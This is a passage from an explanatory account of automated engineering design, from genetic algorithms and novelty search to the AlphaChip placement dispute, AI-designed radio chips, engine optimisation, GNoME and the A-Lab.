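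In nearly all of the problems in this average, a design's score is unrelated to the scores of its neighbours. Wolpert (2020) stresses in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that giving all problems equal weight is a mathematical tool, not a description of the problems people face. Igel and Toussaint explain in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* that the equality holds for a class of problems if and only if every reshuffling of the scores among the designs gives another problem in the class.

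Engineering problems are unlikely to meet that condition. Suppose a small change to a design can never move its score from the lowest possible value to the highest. Shuffling could break that rule by making the best and worst designs neighbours, and the shuffled problem would then fall outside the class. Igel and Toussaint prove that a limit of this kind is enough to make some algorithms better than others. Koza's filters and NASA's antennas therefore do not contradict the theorem.

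However, an engineer still has to find out which algorithm is better. Wolpert and Macready point out that structure in a problem justifies choosing one algorithm over another only if that structure is known and built into the algorithm. They also warn against generalising from good results on a few sample problems. These points weaken the case for an all-purpose invention machine. Success with electrical filters gives little reason to expect success with gearboxes unless the two problems share structure that the search exploits, and someone has to discover and encode that structure in each new field.

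### Toffoli's camera

Toffoli argued that writing the scoring rule could, in practice, defeat the purpose of using a genetic algorithm. He asked the reader to imagine writing a rule that would lead the algorithm from assorted materials to a camera, which needs a lens, a shutter, a light-tight case and a way to move the film. If the rule rewards only good photographs, nearly every early candidate scores zero and nothing guides the search. If it rewards a lens, then a case, then a shutter, it can guide the search, but whoever writes it must already know roughly how to build a camera. The rule must also not reward objects that look like cameras but don't work. Finally, writing it should take much less knowledge and effort than designing the camera directly, a requirement Toffoli thought ambitious applications tended to violate.

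He also thought the comparison with nature was misleading. An engineer's client wants a particular thing, whereas evolution did not have to produce a fast animal when it produced the cheetah; stealth or a different metabolism might have worked as well. In nature, the target also moves as species improve. When some trees grow taller and capture more light, the others must grow taller still, so the challenge rises at a pace the species can follow. Researchers have tried to reproduce such arms races by scoring evolving candidates against each other, with some impressive successes, but the competitors often settled into mediocre stalemates or cycled through the same behaviours.

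Toffoli argued from principle and did not survey how many engineers used the method or why others avoided it. His objection is strongest for products that need several different parts before any of them is useful, and it applies much less to some others. He accepted that a lens could evolve from a simple statement of its function, as happened in Koza's work. NASA's engineers could score an antenna from its signal strength without knowing what shape it should have.

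Rewarding partial progress also gives a search more ways to score points without completing the task. When Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures in 1994, rewarding speed over the ground could favour tall creatures that simply fell over, so he had to let each creature collapse before scoring began. When researchers used evolutionary search to repair a sorting program, one candidate returned an empty list, which passed their test because nothing in it was out of order. Physical tests can have loopholes too. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. Their search produced a circuit that picked up radio waves from nearby computers and passed them on as its output.

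In all these cases, people noticed the fault and could correct the test. But for each correction they had to understand something about the task that they had left out of the score, which adds to the effort Toffoli worried about.

### Arthur and Polak's simulation

Complex products exist, so there must be some way around the camera problem. The economist W. Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak proposed that inventions accumulate, with each useful device becoming a component of later ones. Radio broadcasting, for example, depended on transmitters and receivers, which depended on oscillators and amplifiers, which depended on the vacuum tube.

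Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2006, simulated this process with digital circuits. The program began with one component, a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. It also had a list of "needs", such as comparing or adding numbers. Each step went as follows:

1. The program picked up to 12 components from those available and wired them together at random.
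2. It compared the new circuit's outputs with those that each need called for.
3. If the circuit came closer to meeting a need than any earlier one, or did the same job with fewer parts, the program kept it.
4. It packaged the new circuit as a single component that later circuits could use.

One of the needs was an eight-bit adder, a circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers. It has 16 inputs, so it must respond correctly to 2^16, or 65,536, input combinations. The sum can have nine bits, so there are 2^9, or 512, possible responses to each combination. There are therefore 512^65,536, or about 10^177,554, different functions with these inputs and outputs, and only one of them is addition. Random wiring doesn't produce all functions equally often, and many circuits perform the same function, but a blind search for the complete adder would still be hopeless.

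When Arthur and Polak gave the program a list of needs chosen to lead towards adders, it built one within 64,000 steps. With a broader list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to produce even a four-bit adder. When they removed only the full adder, which adds three single digits, from the focused list, the program failed to find even a two-bit adder in a million steps. There are about 281 trillion (8^16) possible functions the size of a two-bit adder, far too many to search without an intermediate step.

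The intermediate goals also had to be relevant. When the experimenters replaced them with random functions of the same size, the program did worse, and it often couldn't reach complicated random targets. Adders suit this method because engineers can build large ones by repeating smaller ones.

Arthur and Polak's work is good evidence that random combination can produce complex designs when simpler ones are useful in their own right. But they wrote the list of needs themselves, already knowing how adders work. In the economy, buyers supply many of the intermediate goals, as when they paid for amplifiers before anyone had thought of radar. An engineer who wants one new machine has no guarantee that the steps it requires will be profitable.

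### The same task with genetic programming

In Harsh's thesis, genetic programming failed to beat Arthur and Polak's program, which searches by a blind random method. Harsh set 16 goals, from a circuit that inverts one binary digit up to an eight-bit adder. His genetic programming runs used 1,000 candidates for 250 generations, roughly matching the blind method's 250,000 steps.

Genetic programming rarely met more than a few of the simplest goals and never produced a full adder. The blind method regularly produced complex circuits, although it did not finish the hardest goals in every trial. But only the blind method had a library in which every solved goal became a ready-made part, so the comparison was not simply between evolution and chance. In genetic programming, a successful circuit was usually in just one of 1,000 candidates. To reuse it, the program had to pick that candidate as a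 parent and then happen to copy the whole circuit instead of a fragment.

In another experiment, Harsh prevented the blind program from reusing partly successful circuits, leaving it only the basic components and its complete solutions to earlier goals. It then failed to finish even relatively simple goals, which suggests that the library was important. The order of the work also mattered. The program normally worked on only the next three unsolved goals, and when Harsh let it work on all the unsolved goals at once, it took longer and left many unfinished.

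Harsh suspected several other causes for the failure of genetic programming. The target changed whenever the program solved a goal, which left the population adapted to the wrong task. Candidates tended to swell with useless code, and the truth tables he used to represent circuits may have restricted the search. His population of 1,000 was also far smaller than the half-million or more that Koza often used. Harsh did not test these explanations separately, so his result shows only that one ordinary version of genetic programming failed.

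Harsh's work also bears on whether accumulated inventions speed up further invention. He had hoped to see the exponential improvement that many real technologies show, but even the successful blind method slowed over time and went through long periods without improvement. Reusable components were not enough to produce acceleration in this simulation, because the difficulty of the remaining goals rose faster than the growing library could offset. Harsh cautions that his score measured a circuit's correctness, not its value, and that the model probably left out something important about human engineering, such as learning.

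### Searching for novelty

If nobody can list the intermediate goals in advance, a search might do better to collect anything new. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed this idea into a method called novelty search. It ignores how close a candidate is to the target and rewards it for behaving differently from earlier ones. The program keeps an archive of past behaviours and scores each candidate by its average distance from the k most similar ones:

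ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the new behaviour and μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour. People must still decide how to measure the distance between two behaviours, and the program checks every candidate against the real target to determine when to stop.

In experiments published in 2011, Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The ordinary search rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit, while novelty search rewarded them for finishing where few robots had finished before. In a moderately difficult maze, both succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with about 56,000 for the ordinary search.

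The second maze had dead ends close to the exit, so a robot had to leave an apparently good position to find the real route. The ordinary search solved it in three of 40 runs, selecting networks at random solved it in four, and novelty search solved it in 39. Distance to the exit was no better a guide than random selection, while rewarding robots for reaching new positions eventually led some of them around the dead ends.

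Lehman and Stanley designed this maze to mislead the ordinary search, so the size of the advantage doesn't carry over to engineering in general. When they removed two outer walls, robots could reach endless new positions by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search solved the maze in only five runs out of 100, compared with two for the ordinary search. Novelty search is useful when the possibilities are limited enough that new behaviour tends to reveal something about the task. It offers little to a client who needs a particular product by a particular date, which was Toffoli's objection to treating natural evolution as a model for engineering.

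### Which obstacles faster computers could remove

Slow evaluation is the obstacle that more and faster computers reduce most directly. They help less when evaluating a design requires a physical experiment or a person's judgement.

Faster computers help much less when a problem lacks intermediate goals. On a Royal Road problem, the simple hill climber needs slightly more than 2^K evaluations to complete one block of K digits, because its score does not rise until the block is finished. It can solve eight blocks of eight digits in about 6,500 evaluations, but a single block of 64 would take more than 10^19. If computing power doubles every 18 months, as Koza assumed, each doubling lets the search complete a block only one digit longer in the same time.

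How designs are encoded determines whether a search can use near misses to find better designs. In an analogue filter, a slightly larger capacitor usually changes the behaviour slightly, so the score can guide the next attempt. In Harsh's digital circuits, one altered connection might change a large part of the output or none of it. A faster computer tests more candidates but doesn't change how the score responds to changes in the design. A better encoding can make the score a more useful guide, but finding one usually takes knowledge of the field.

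Even with a suitable coding, most random changes to a design are wasted, because mutation and crossover alter it without regard to what its parts do. An engineer who sees a circuit fail, by contrast, can often work out which part to alter. Language models later became a better source of variation for programs.

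## Learned chip layout and the dispute over its results, 2020 to 2026

In April 2020 a team at Google posted a first account of a reinforcement learning method for laying out chips, designed to improve with experience. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who have since founded a chip-design company, led the work, which was published in *Nature* in June 2021. Google has called the method AlphaChip since 2024. It has used the method's layouts in several generations of its own AI chips, but researchers still disagree about whether the method beats older ones.

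### Placing blocks one at a time

AlphaChip handles one part of chip layout, the placement of macros, which are large components such as memory arrays. A section of a chip can contain hundreds of macros and many thousands of standard cells, which are small pieces of logic. Layout usually begins with the macros, and software then fits the standard cells around them. Badly placed macros lead to long wires and crowded areas that may be impossible to fix in later steps.

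Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, describe how the code that Google released works:

1. The program divides the chip area into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters.
2. A neural network chooses a grid square for the first macro, then for the second, and so on until it has placed them all.
3. A simpler program positions the clusters by treating each connection as a force that pulls two components together, while overlapping components push each other apart.
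4. The evaluator scores the finished layout, and the network trains on that score.

The score is a cost, so lower is better:

cost = wire length + γ × density + λ × congestion

To estimate wire length, the evaluator draws the smallest rectangle around each group of points to be connected and adds its width to its height. For points at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 5), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. The evaluator averages these estimates and scales them to the chip area. Density is the average for the fullest tenth of the grid squares. Congestion is the average for the 5% of places where wiring is most crowded.

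Cheng and colleagues set both weights, γ and λ, to 0.5 on the advice of Google engineers. In 18 training runs on Ariane, a small open-source processor, the average layout scored 0.106 for wire length, 0.528 for density and 1.047 for congestion. Wire length accounts for only 12% of the weighted total of about 0.89, so a search can improve the score considerably without shortening the wires. None of the three terms measures timing, which is whether signals arrive soon enough for the chip to run at its intended speed.

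AlphaChip also gets no score until it has placed every macro, as Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* The version of Ariane in these tests has 133 macros, so the network has to learn from a single score which of its 133 placements were good.

Pre-training is supposed to make up for this. The network is first trained on other blocks, and what it learns about crowding and long wires should carry over to a new block if the new one is similar enough. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) call this the method's key advantage in *That Chip Has Sailed*. In the *Nature* experiments, the team pre-trained the network on 20 blocks for 48 hours. On Ariane, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one could produce in six. If both ran on the same hardware, pre-training saved about 42 hours per block,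 and the total time saved would exceed the time spent on pre-training by the second block.

### Layouts in Google's own chips

The *Nature* paper claimed that AlphaChip could produce layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than those of human engineers. Since then, Google's main evidence has been its use of AlphaChip layouts in its own chips. Goldie and colleagues report that 10 AlphaChip layouts went into the TPU v5e, which taped out in August 2020, 15 into the TPU v5p in September 2021, and 25 into Trillium, the next generation, in October 2022. Another seven went into Axion, a general-purpose processor for data centres. They also report that AlphaChip's share of the blocks and its lead over human experts grew with each TPU generation.

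A company is unlikely to put bad layouts into a product as important as the TPU, so these figures show that AlphaChip's layouts were at least good enough to manufacture. They are weaker evidence that no other method would have done better. Igor Markov, a chip layout specialist at Synopsys, which sells competing software, argues in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that some blocks don't affect a chip's speed, and that a company might use its own tool on those even if the tool were inferior. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd. They write that they had to work for a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip's layouts were beating those of human experts.

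Google also ran a more direct comparison in May 2020, obtaining layouts for each of 20 TPU blocks from AlphaChip, human experts and two leading commercial tools. The engineer responsible for each block ranked its layouts by their final measurements, without knowing which method had produced which, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. It beat the other on 15, lost on one and tied on four. If two methods were equally good, one or the other would win at least 13 of 17 untied comparisons by luck about one time in 20, and at least 15 of 16 about one time in 2,000.

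This is the best evidence in AlphaChip's favour, because the judges didn't know which method had produced each layout and the blocks were real products. But Google has not published the layouts or named the tools, and Goldie and colleagues explain that standard licence agreements forbid public comparisons with commercial software. Outsiders therefore can't check how well Google's staff set up the competing tools, which can greatly affect the result.

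### Tests against stronger baselines

Cheng and colleagues, at the University of California, San Diego, ran the most thorough outside test. One of them, Andrew Kahng, had reviewed the original paper for *Nature*, and his group had written RePlAce, one of the programs that Google claimed to beat. The team laid out three open processor designs, with 133, 220 and 324 macros, in both a 45-nanometre technology and a newer 12-nanometre one. It compared Google's code with simulated annealing, RePlAce, a program from Nvidia, a commercial tool from Cadence and layouts by human experts. The team then completed every layout with the same Cadence software, so it could measure finished wiring, power and timing as well as Google's score.

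Simulated annealing scored better than Google's method in four of the six cases and produced shorter wires in five. The Cadence tool produced shorter wires in all six, by 14% to 41%. Human experts did better than Google's method on the two larger designs. On 17 older public test circuits, annealing scored better every time.

Google's method did beat annealing in four of the six cases on total timing violation, the sum of the delays by which signals miss their deadlines. For Ariane in the 45-nanometre technology, it had the lowest total of all six methods, at 25.8 nanoseconds. But over 18 runs of the same task it averaged 65.3 nanoseconds, with a standard deviation of 36.9, so the 25.8 figure was partly luck.

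Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, compiled the run times from this study, in hours:

| Design (45 nm) | Google's method | Simulated annealing | Cadence tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 32.31 | 12.50 | 0.05 |
| BlackParrot | 50.51 | 12.50 | 0.33 |
| MemPool | 81.23 | 12.50 | 1.97 |

Critics often quote the figures for Ariane, as Markov does in *Updates Spark Uproar* in Communications of the ACM. Google's method ran without pre-training, which should have made it slower. The researchers capped annealing at 12.5 hours, so that figure doesn't show how long it needed. On the other hand, the Cadence tool placed every component in the time shown, whereas the other two methods placed only the macros and left the rest to commercial software.

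These times affect how much learned placement could speed up layout. Google compared its six hours with the "days or weeks" that human engineers take, and Markov complains that the *Nature* paper didn't explain what that time included. If a commercial tool takes three minutes, a six-hour method saves time only if its layouts are good enough to spare engineers later rounds of correction.

Google's researchers had also compared AlphaChip with two older methods, simulated annealing and RePlAce, and AlphaChip had performed better. Markov attributes the difference largely to how they ran the older methods. Their annealing program could swap, shift and mirror macros. In an unpublished paper, a second group at Google also let the program move a macro to a new place and shuffle several at once, and gave it a better starting layout. With these changes, annealing usually beat AlphaChip and took less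 time. RePlAce is designed to move very large numbers of individual components, but according to Markov the *Nature* team gave it standard cells already grouped into clusters, which removed its main advantage.

A few simple additions to simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, reversed the result. Researchers usually put far more effort into their own method than into the one they compare it with, so a new method can win just because the old one was badly tuned. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a baseline should be the best earlier method available, carefully implemented. The same standard applies to Google's blind test and to the published comparisons.

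Patrick Madden of Binghamton University calculated that Google's method needs 35% more wiring than RePlAce on average, and that annealing needs 17% more than RePlAce. His figures for Google's method came from Cheng and colleagues' runs, so his comparison is not fully independent evidence against AlphaChip. In a 2023 macro placement contest, the six best teams all used traditional optimisation without machine learning. Google did not enter, and the contest penalised slow programs, so it was not a direct test of AlphaChip.

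### Four objections and a second test

Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego team had not tested their method as the *Nature* paper described it. Their main objections were that the team had skipped pre-training, used too little computing power, stopped training too early and tested on outdated chip technology. They also pointed out that the study had not gone through peer review. Cheng and colleagues responded with an updated assessment, which a peer-reviewed IEEE journal accepted in December 2025.

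The most important objection was that Cheng and colleagues had not pre-trained AlphaChip, so it started without having learned from earlier layouts. They had left out pre-training because it wasn't necessary according to Google's instructions, and Google had not yet released a pre-trained model. For the update they used the model that Google released in August 2024, which had been pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. They also pre-trained their own models, for example on seven variants of Ariane with the external connections flipped or shifted along the edge.

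On Ariane, pre-training made little difference to speed. A network that started from scratch reached a good layout about as quickly as the pre-trained ones, whereas a paper from Google's side had reported that it took five times as long. On larger designs, pre-training clearly helped. In a 12-nanometre version of BlackParrot, Google's pre-trained model produced wires 16% shorter than training from scratch did. On a design with 532 macros, which the team made by combining four copies of Ariane, training from scratch failed completely and the pre-trained models succeeded. The original study had therefore underestimated AlphaChip on large designs, as Goldie and colleagues said. But for the 532-macro design, the older methods remained ahead:

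| Method | Estimated wire length (metres) | Google's score (lower is better) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, Google's pre-trained model | 3.89 | 0.707 | 188.69 |
| AlphaChip, San Diego's pre-trained model | 5.53 | 0.772 | 174.07 |
| Simulated annealing | 3.42 | 0.693 | 9.97 |
| RePlAce | 3.73 | 0.950 | 0.17 |
| Cadence tool | 3.05 | 0.992 | 0.08 |
| Human expert | 3.83 | 1.233 | not given |

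Simulated annealing beat AlphaChip on Google's own score in about a twentieth of the time. The team had strengthened its annealing program with a 1994 technique called "go with the winners", which replaces weak runs with copies of stronger ones, much like selection in a genetic algorithm. The Cadence tool scored poorly but produced the shortest wires, and it took about five minutes.

The answer on computing power is less complete. The *Nature* team used 16 graphics processors and 512 collectors, programs that generate practice layouts for the network to learn from. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues used eight graphics processors and 26 collectors. In the update they raised the number of collectors to 256 but kept the eight graphics processors, so they had half the original number of each. They say no gap remains, because a follow-up paper from Google reported good results with eight graphics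 processors and because adding collectors beyond 256 brought little extra speed. The argument is reasonable, but only a run with the full hardware would settle the question. AlphaChip still had much more computing power than annealing, which used 80 processor threads and no graphics processors.

In response to the complaint about stopping early, the team doubled the length of training and ran each failed case several times before counting it as a failure. These runs showed that, even with the same design, settings, random seed and machine, one run could settle on a good layout while another never improved. An engineer using such a tool might need several runs to get one usable result.

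Goldie and colleagues had also objected that 45- and 12-nanometre chips present different wiring problems from the sub-7-nanometre TPU blocks in the *Nature* paper. Cheng and colleagues therefore added an open academic 7-nanometre technology and converted Google's 7-nanometre version of Ariane into a form that standard tools can read. Annealing and human experts still generally outperformed the learned method. These designs are closer to modern chips, but they are not TPU blocks.

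AlphaChip won some of the new comparisons. On the 12-nanometre MemPool, Google's pre-trained model got a slightly better score than annealing and about 2% shorter wires, and on the 12-nanometre BlackParrot it had better timing. The update also contradicted one of the original criticisms. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues had found that Google's code used a commercial tool's initial placement of the components, a step the *Nature* paper didn't mention, and that removing this information lengthened the wires by up to about 10%. Goldie and colleagues had seen no such effect on a TPU block, and the San Diego team found none in the updated test either.

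The same study gives a reason to doubt that more training would help much. The team compared the scores of 30 good AlphaChip layouts of Ariane with measurements of the finished designs. The rank correlation was 0.40 for wire length but only 0.05 for the worst timing violation. This means that, of two layouts, the one with the better score had shorter wires about 70% of the time and a smaller worst timing violation about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Goldie and colleagues reply that such scores are often only weakly related to the real goal, and that language models learn a great deal from predicting the next word, which is a similarly noisy task. They also objected that the original test left out poorer layouts, where the score might be a better guide. The updated test leaves them out too. Among good layouts, however, a search that keeps lowering this score will do little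 to make the chip faster.

Chen and colleagues, at Nanjing University and Huawei, also blame the scoring for learned placement falling short of expert quality. They argue that experts consider things nobody has managed to put into a formula, so the system they built learns a scoring rule from experts' finished layouts. It treats each layout as a series of placements and learns to prefer the expert's position for a macro to a random one. On the designs that supplied the training examples, its layouts were comparable to the experts'. One version of the rule was much less accurate on a design unlike those it had learned from.

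Cheng and colleagues don't know why identical runs end differently, or how to prevent it without much extra computing. Pre-training worked with three or four variants of MemPool but failed with five or seven, and they ask how much more computing or training would fix that. They also ask how much the pre-training designs should differ from the target. They consider it an open question whether classical methods will continue to outperform learned ones on large problems of this kind.

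### Why nobody can repeat the original experiment

The results from Google and San Diego could both be correct, because AlphaChip was trained on TPU blocks and may work better on new TPU blocks than on other kinds of processor. Markov himself suggests it could be useful when Google lays out successive revisions of the same chip.

Outsiders can't test this without the TPU blocks, which Google has not released. It also hasn't released the training data for its pre-trained model, so researchers can't rule out that a public test design was among the training blocks. Google's code lacks the annealing program that the *Nature* paper used as a baseline. Cheng and colleagues wrote in the updated assessment that, as of November 2025, they knew of no published reproduction of the paper's claims by anyone else. Google says that a second team within the company reproduced them before it released the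 code.

The second Google group had access to TPU blocks, and it reported that annealing did better and that pre-training made little difference. But an internal Google committee decided that the experiments did not support the group's conclusions, and Google did not approve the paper for publication. Goldie and colleagues add that Markov was an author of that paper and did not say so when he cited it as a separate evaluation. The two groups with access to the same designs reached opposite conclusions that nobody else can check.

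Google's researchers made a similar complaint about the San Diego study. They wrote that they had asked more than ten times for the processed circuit files behind the 45-nanometre results but had not received them. The 12-nanometre technology is proprietary. Cheng and colleagues have since published the code, scripts and data for the updated study.

*Nature* also investigated. In September 2023 it warned readers that the paper's performance claims were in question, and a year later it removed the warning and published an addendum by the authors. According to Goldie and colleagues, an editor told them that little in the paper needed correcting. They also reject misconduct accusations by Markov and others. The investigation ended without a retraction, but it did not supply the missing comparison with the best existing tools. Google could provide one without revealing TPU designs by publishing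 results on public test circuits. *Communications of the ACM* asked the company for such results and did not receive any.

### Princeton's radio-frequency chips

Radio-frequency chips send and receive the signals in phones, car radars and satellite links. At these high frequencies, the shape of the metal on the chip affects the signal, so engineers have to design the shapes along with the circuit. IEEE IMS's *AI-Enabled End-to-End RF and RFIC Design*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, describes the usual approach, in which engineers start from a standard template and adjust it, either by trying many settings in turn or with a population-based search such as a genetic algorithm. The template limits the designs the search can reach, as the four-armed coding did for NASA's first evolved antenna.

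Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University uses inverse design, which starts from the behaviour an engineer wants and looks for a structure that produces it. The system has three main parts. Reinforcement learning explores possible circuits without human examples, which Sengupta compares to how Google's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. A trained emulator estimates how a metal structure will behave. According to AInauten News's summary of his account, the emulator takes milliseconds, while conventional electromagnetic simulation is slow. A diffusion model, a type also used to generate images, then produces a structure ready for manufacture. *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026) reports that this takes about six minutes.

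Evaluating a design with the emulator takes much less computation, but a search can select designs that score well only because of the emulator's errors. The Princeton group therefore had to build and measure real chips to show that the designs worked.

Sengupta reports that the group's prototypes beat the best silicon circuits in bandwidth, power and efficiency. One was an amplifier from 2023, whose layout he compared to a QR code because it lacked the usual symmetry. AInauten News' *AI Is Designing Radio Chips That Humans Couldn’t Even Imagine* gives its range as 30 to 100 gigahertz, wide enough that it could do work that might otherwise need several amplifiers. New India Abroad's *Sengupta-led wireless chip study bags IEEE Award* reports that the *IEEE Journal of Solid-State Circuits* gave Sengupta, Zheng Liu and Emir Ali Karahan its best-paper award for 2023 for their work on AI-driven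 design.

Working prototypes are stronger evidence than a simulated score, because a physical chip either amplifies a signal or doesn't. But the comparison with other circuits is Sengupta's own, and a few successful prototypes don't show how often the system's designs fail.

Estimates of the time saved depend on the baseline here too. TechNews' *普林斯頓大學用 AI 設計射頻晶片，數月流程壓縮至 6 分鐘* (2026) compares the six minutes with the months that experienced engineers spend on repeated simulation and adjustment. MathWorks, which sells engineering software, compares minutes with the weeks that conventional algorithms take. Neither figure includes the time to manufacture and test the chip.

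Engineers still have to specify what the chip should do, and the published work covered only part of a device. Sengupta told SciTechDaily that later research would link several structures and use the system to design entire wireless chips. According to Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025), he now directs a government and industry project to automate this kind of design, with a grant of nearly $10 million.

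Another way to automate the work is to give an AI agent the software engineers already use. Nagulu (2026), in *TACS-RF*, had the language model Claude Opus 4.8 operate standard design and simulation tools to produce a transmitter for frequencies of 240 to 251 gigahertz. The agent worked "semi-autonomously", sharing with a human the design of the oscillator, amplifiers, frequency doubler, antenna and the connections between them. The transmitter would deliver about 3 to 4 milliwatts while consuming 361 milliwatts. Those figures appear to come from simulation, so the design has not yet been tested as a physical chip, as Princeton's prototypes were.

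## Materials, medicines and engines, 2000 to 2026

Machine-driven design suits electronics because simulators predict most circuits well. Designers of engines, materials and medicines have slower or less reliable simulators, and they eventually have to make and test their designs. The benefit of faster design in these fields depends on how long making and testing take and how many of the proposals work.

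### Diesel engines at Wisconsin and Argonne

In 2000 Peter Senecal, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, used a genetic algorithm to improve a heavy-duty diesel truck engine. He varied six settings, including the timing and pressure of fuel injection and the amount of exhaust gas fed back into the cylinders. *Building better engines through natural selection*, a university news article (Mattmiller, 2000), reports that each search began with five candidates, four of them random and one using the best settings already known. A simulation scored them, and the two best became the parents of the next generation.

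The search simulated 200 to 250 of about a billion possible combinations. Mattmiller's claim that it took weeks instead of decades overstates the time saved, because engineers would not otherwise have tried every combination. The best design produced about a third of the nitric oxide and half the soot of the best available technology, and used 15% less fuel.

Senecal's thesis, *Development of a Methodology for Internal Combustion Engine Design* (2000), reports that an existing laboratory engine running on one set of predicted settings behaved much as the simulation had predicted. The runs that aimed at ultra-low emissions used more recirculated exhaust than the experimental data covered, and their results were only predictions. The engine test therefore supports the simulator, but not necessarily those predictions.

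The Wisconsin group later used a genetic algorithm to control a real engine, scoring each candidate group of settings by its measured emissions. In *Experimental Optimization of a Heavy-Duty Diesel Engine Using Automated Genetic Algorithms*, Thiel, Klingbeil and Reitz compared the algorithm at one operating point with a standard statistical method, which fits a curve to a planned set of experiments. The two methods found similar settings, and both met the emission limits for 2002 to 2004, so the genetic algorithm had no clear advantage in the quality of the result.

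The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, presented Senecal's work as an early example of automated engineering that would spread as computing power grew. Simulation remained slow, so researchers at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago reduced the delay with a surrogate, a machine-learning model that estimates the full simulation's results. They described the method in *A Machine Learning–Genetic Algorithm (ML-GA) Approach for Rapid Optimization*.

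The team first used an ordinary genetic algorithm to optimise nine parameters of a 15-litre Cummins truck engine running on a gasoline-like fuel. Each simulation took about 12 hours and each generation had to wait for the one before it, so the 98 generations took around 50 days. For the new method, the team simulated 2,048 random designs on a supercomputer, which took about two weeks including time in the queue, and trained a surrogate model to predict the results. The genetic algorithm could then test 35,000 candidates on the surrogate in ten minutes or less. The team estimates the total time saved at 75% or more. The new method used more simulations than the old one, but they could all run at the same time.

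The ordinary genetic algorithm's best design used 1.7% less fuel than the original engine, and the faster method found a nearly identical one. The best of the 2,048 random designs had already achieved a little over half of the improvement in score. For the chosen design, the surrogate predicted only about half as much soot as a full simulation did. The error did no harm because both figures were within the limit, but a bigger error could have led the search to a useless design. Owoyele, Pal and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *Application of an automated machine learning-genetic algorithm (AutoML-GA)* by repeatedly simulating the designs that the surrogate predicted would perform best and retraining it on the results.

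The team checked its final design with another simulation, not with an engine. Engineers from Aramco and Cummins built and tested a gasoline engine based on a 15-litre diesel. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2022) report 2% to 3% better fuel consumption than the diesel in *An Experimental and Computational Investigation of Tailor-Developed Combustion and Air-Handling System Concepts*. They call their approach "analysis-led" but don't attribute the design to Argonne's method.

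Argonne licensed the software to Parallel Works in January 2021. Hall (2021), in *Argonne National Laboratory's machine learning software streamlines design time*, lists early users in the car, defence and heavy-vehicle industries, and writes that such tools cut months off the time products take to reach consumers. Argonne's figures cover only the search for a design. Manufacturers still have to make the parts, run the engine and show regulators that it meets emission limits.

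### How GNoME finds candidate crystals

Batteries, solar panels and computer chips all depend on inorganic crystals, and new crystals could improve them. Google DeepMind's GNoME, announced in November 2023, searches for crystals that should be stable. A compound is stable if no combination of other compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy. For example, a compound with an energy of −1.00 electronvolts per atom should not decompose if the lowest-energy alternative has −0.95. If someone later finds an alternative at −1.03, the compound no longer counts as stable.

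Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, describe a cycle that ran for six rounds:

1. The program proposes candidates by replacing some or all of the atoms of one element in a known crystal with another element. This produced more than a billion candidates over the six rounds.
2. A neural network estimates each candidate's energy, and the program discards those that are unlikely to be stable.
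3. A slower calculation based on quantum mechanics, called density functional theory, checks the rest.
4. The results become training data for the network, and the new crystals become starting points for the next round.

In a second version of the cycle, the network evaluates only the chemical formula, and the program then tries 100 random arrangements of the atoms.

In the first round, the calculation confirmed fewer than 6% of the candidates that the network had selected from modified crystals. By the last round, it confirmed more than 80%. The results of one search improved the next, but the whole cycle took place inside computers.

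GNoME predicted that 2.2 million structures would be more stable than the known alternatives. Comparing these structures with each other left 381,000 new crystals on the final list. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. Because GNoME had started from databases as of March 2021, these matches are good evidence that it can predict real materials. But nobody made them because GNoME had suggested them, so they don't show that it saved any time. They don't give a success rate either, since chemists haven't tried to make most of the others. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) found that chemists had recently made 17 of the structures in the GNoME data.

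Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, acknowledge that each new stable crystal can take months of experiments. A stable crystal is also not necessarily useful. GNoME's list includes 528 promising lithium-ion conductors, for example, but someone has to make each one and measure how well it conducts before a battery company can consider it.

### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

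On the same day, *Nature* also published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), which describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. The A-Lab was supposed to close the gap between predicting materials and making them. It chose recipes using models trained on the scientific literature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces and measured how the products scattered X-rays. Software identified the products by comparing their X-ray patterns with those of possible compounds. If less than half of the product was the intended compound, the system tried another recipe.

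The original paper reported that the A-Lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Within months, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new.

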